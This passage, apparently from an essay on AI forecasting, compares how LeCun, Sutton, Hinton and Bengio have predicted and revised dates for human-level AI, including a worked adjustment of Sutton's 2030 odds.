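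LeCun is now selling an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial interest in their being a dead end. But he held that opinion long before it could raise him any money, as Legg did with his date. LeCun's timeline has also become shorter. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer. He now disagrees with Hinton and Bengio more about how to reach human-level AI than about when it will arrive.

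### Sutton's odds

By 2015, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award several years after Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, had estimated a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never arrive. He gave these figures in his slides for a talk titled *Creating Human-level AI*, which was also the title of the session on timelines at the Puerto Rico conference.

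Sutton thought human-level AI would "very probably" arrive and put the probability at 90%. He did not doubt that machines could think, and the exception he named was humanity destroying itself first. He argued that people are biological machines, so researchers will eventually understand how they work and improve on the design, and that the economic rewards would be too great for anyone to resist or forbid. He based his date on the falling price of computing, showing that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, and on a history in which large-scale search and learning kept beating hand-built knowledge. He later published the argument from that history as "The Bitter Lesson".

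The same slides extrapolated the ratings of Go programs and projected that a computer would become world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, nine years earlier than that, using reinforcement learning, the field Sutton had helped to found. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had been Sutton's doctoral student.

In 2025, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reported that he gave the same odds for 2030 and 2040. Keeping the numbers is itself a revision, because ten years had passed without human-level AI. If his original 25% was spread evenly over the 15 years from 2015, about 17 points of it had gone by 2025. The chance of arrival in the remaining five years should then have been

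(25 − 16.7) / (100 − 16.7) ≈ 10%

Sutton still said 25%. Either he had put most of the original probability in the late 2020s, or he had become more optimistic without saying so.

Language models weren't what encouraged Sutton. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, he called them a dead end because, as his host summarized it, they can't keep learning on the job. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) argued that future AI will learn from its own experience instead of from human data. LeCun also rejects language models, but he had given learning from rewards a minor role, calling it the cherry on the cake, while Sutton gives it the main one.

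### How much weight the revisions deserve

Knowing how to build neural networks is evidently different from knowing how fast they will improve. Hinton gave 2070 as his forecast, while his former student Ilya Sutskever thought in 2017 that AGI might arrive between 2023 and 2025, though Hinton understood the networks as well as anyone alive and Sutskever understood them about equally well. The founders of the method had also spent decades watching it disappoint people. That experience is useful for judging what a network can't do yet, but it is little help in predicting what happens when a company spends a thousand times as much on one.

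Hinton's and Bengio's later estimates deserve more weight than their first ones because they had seen GPT-4 and could explain what had changed. Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since the new view made their life's work look dangerous. But sincere people can still be wrong about dates, and Hinton has said of his own estimates of catastrophe that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

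Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both men gave 5 to 20 years within a few months of each other, in response to the same few systems. LeCun saw those systems too and was not persuaded. Hinton's dates have also moved in the same direction every time he has revised them. A forecaster who can guess the direction of his next revision should make that revision immediately, so Hinton has either been reacting too slowly or following the mood around him. His alarm in November 2026 came from listening to Christiano rather than from a discovery of his own.

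Bengio's forecast is the easiest of these to check, since he gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043. Carl Shulman's earlier objection to Legg's narrow window also applies to Bengio's, because LeCun is as well informed and allows for much longer. Hinton gave the same range with little confidence, and his was probably the better forecast.
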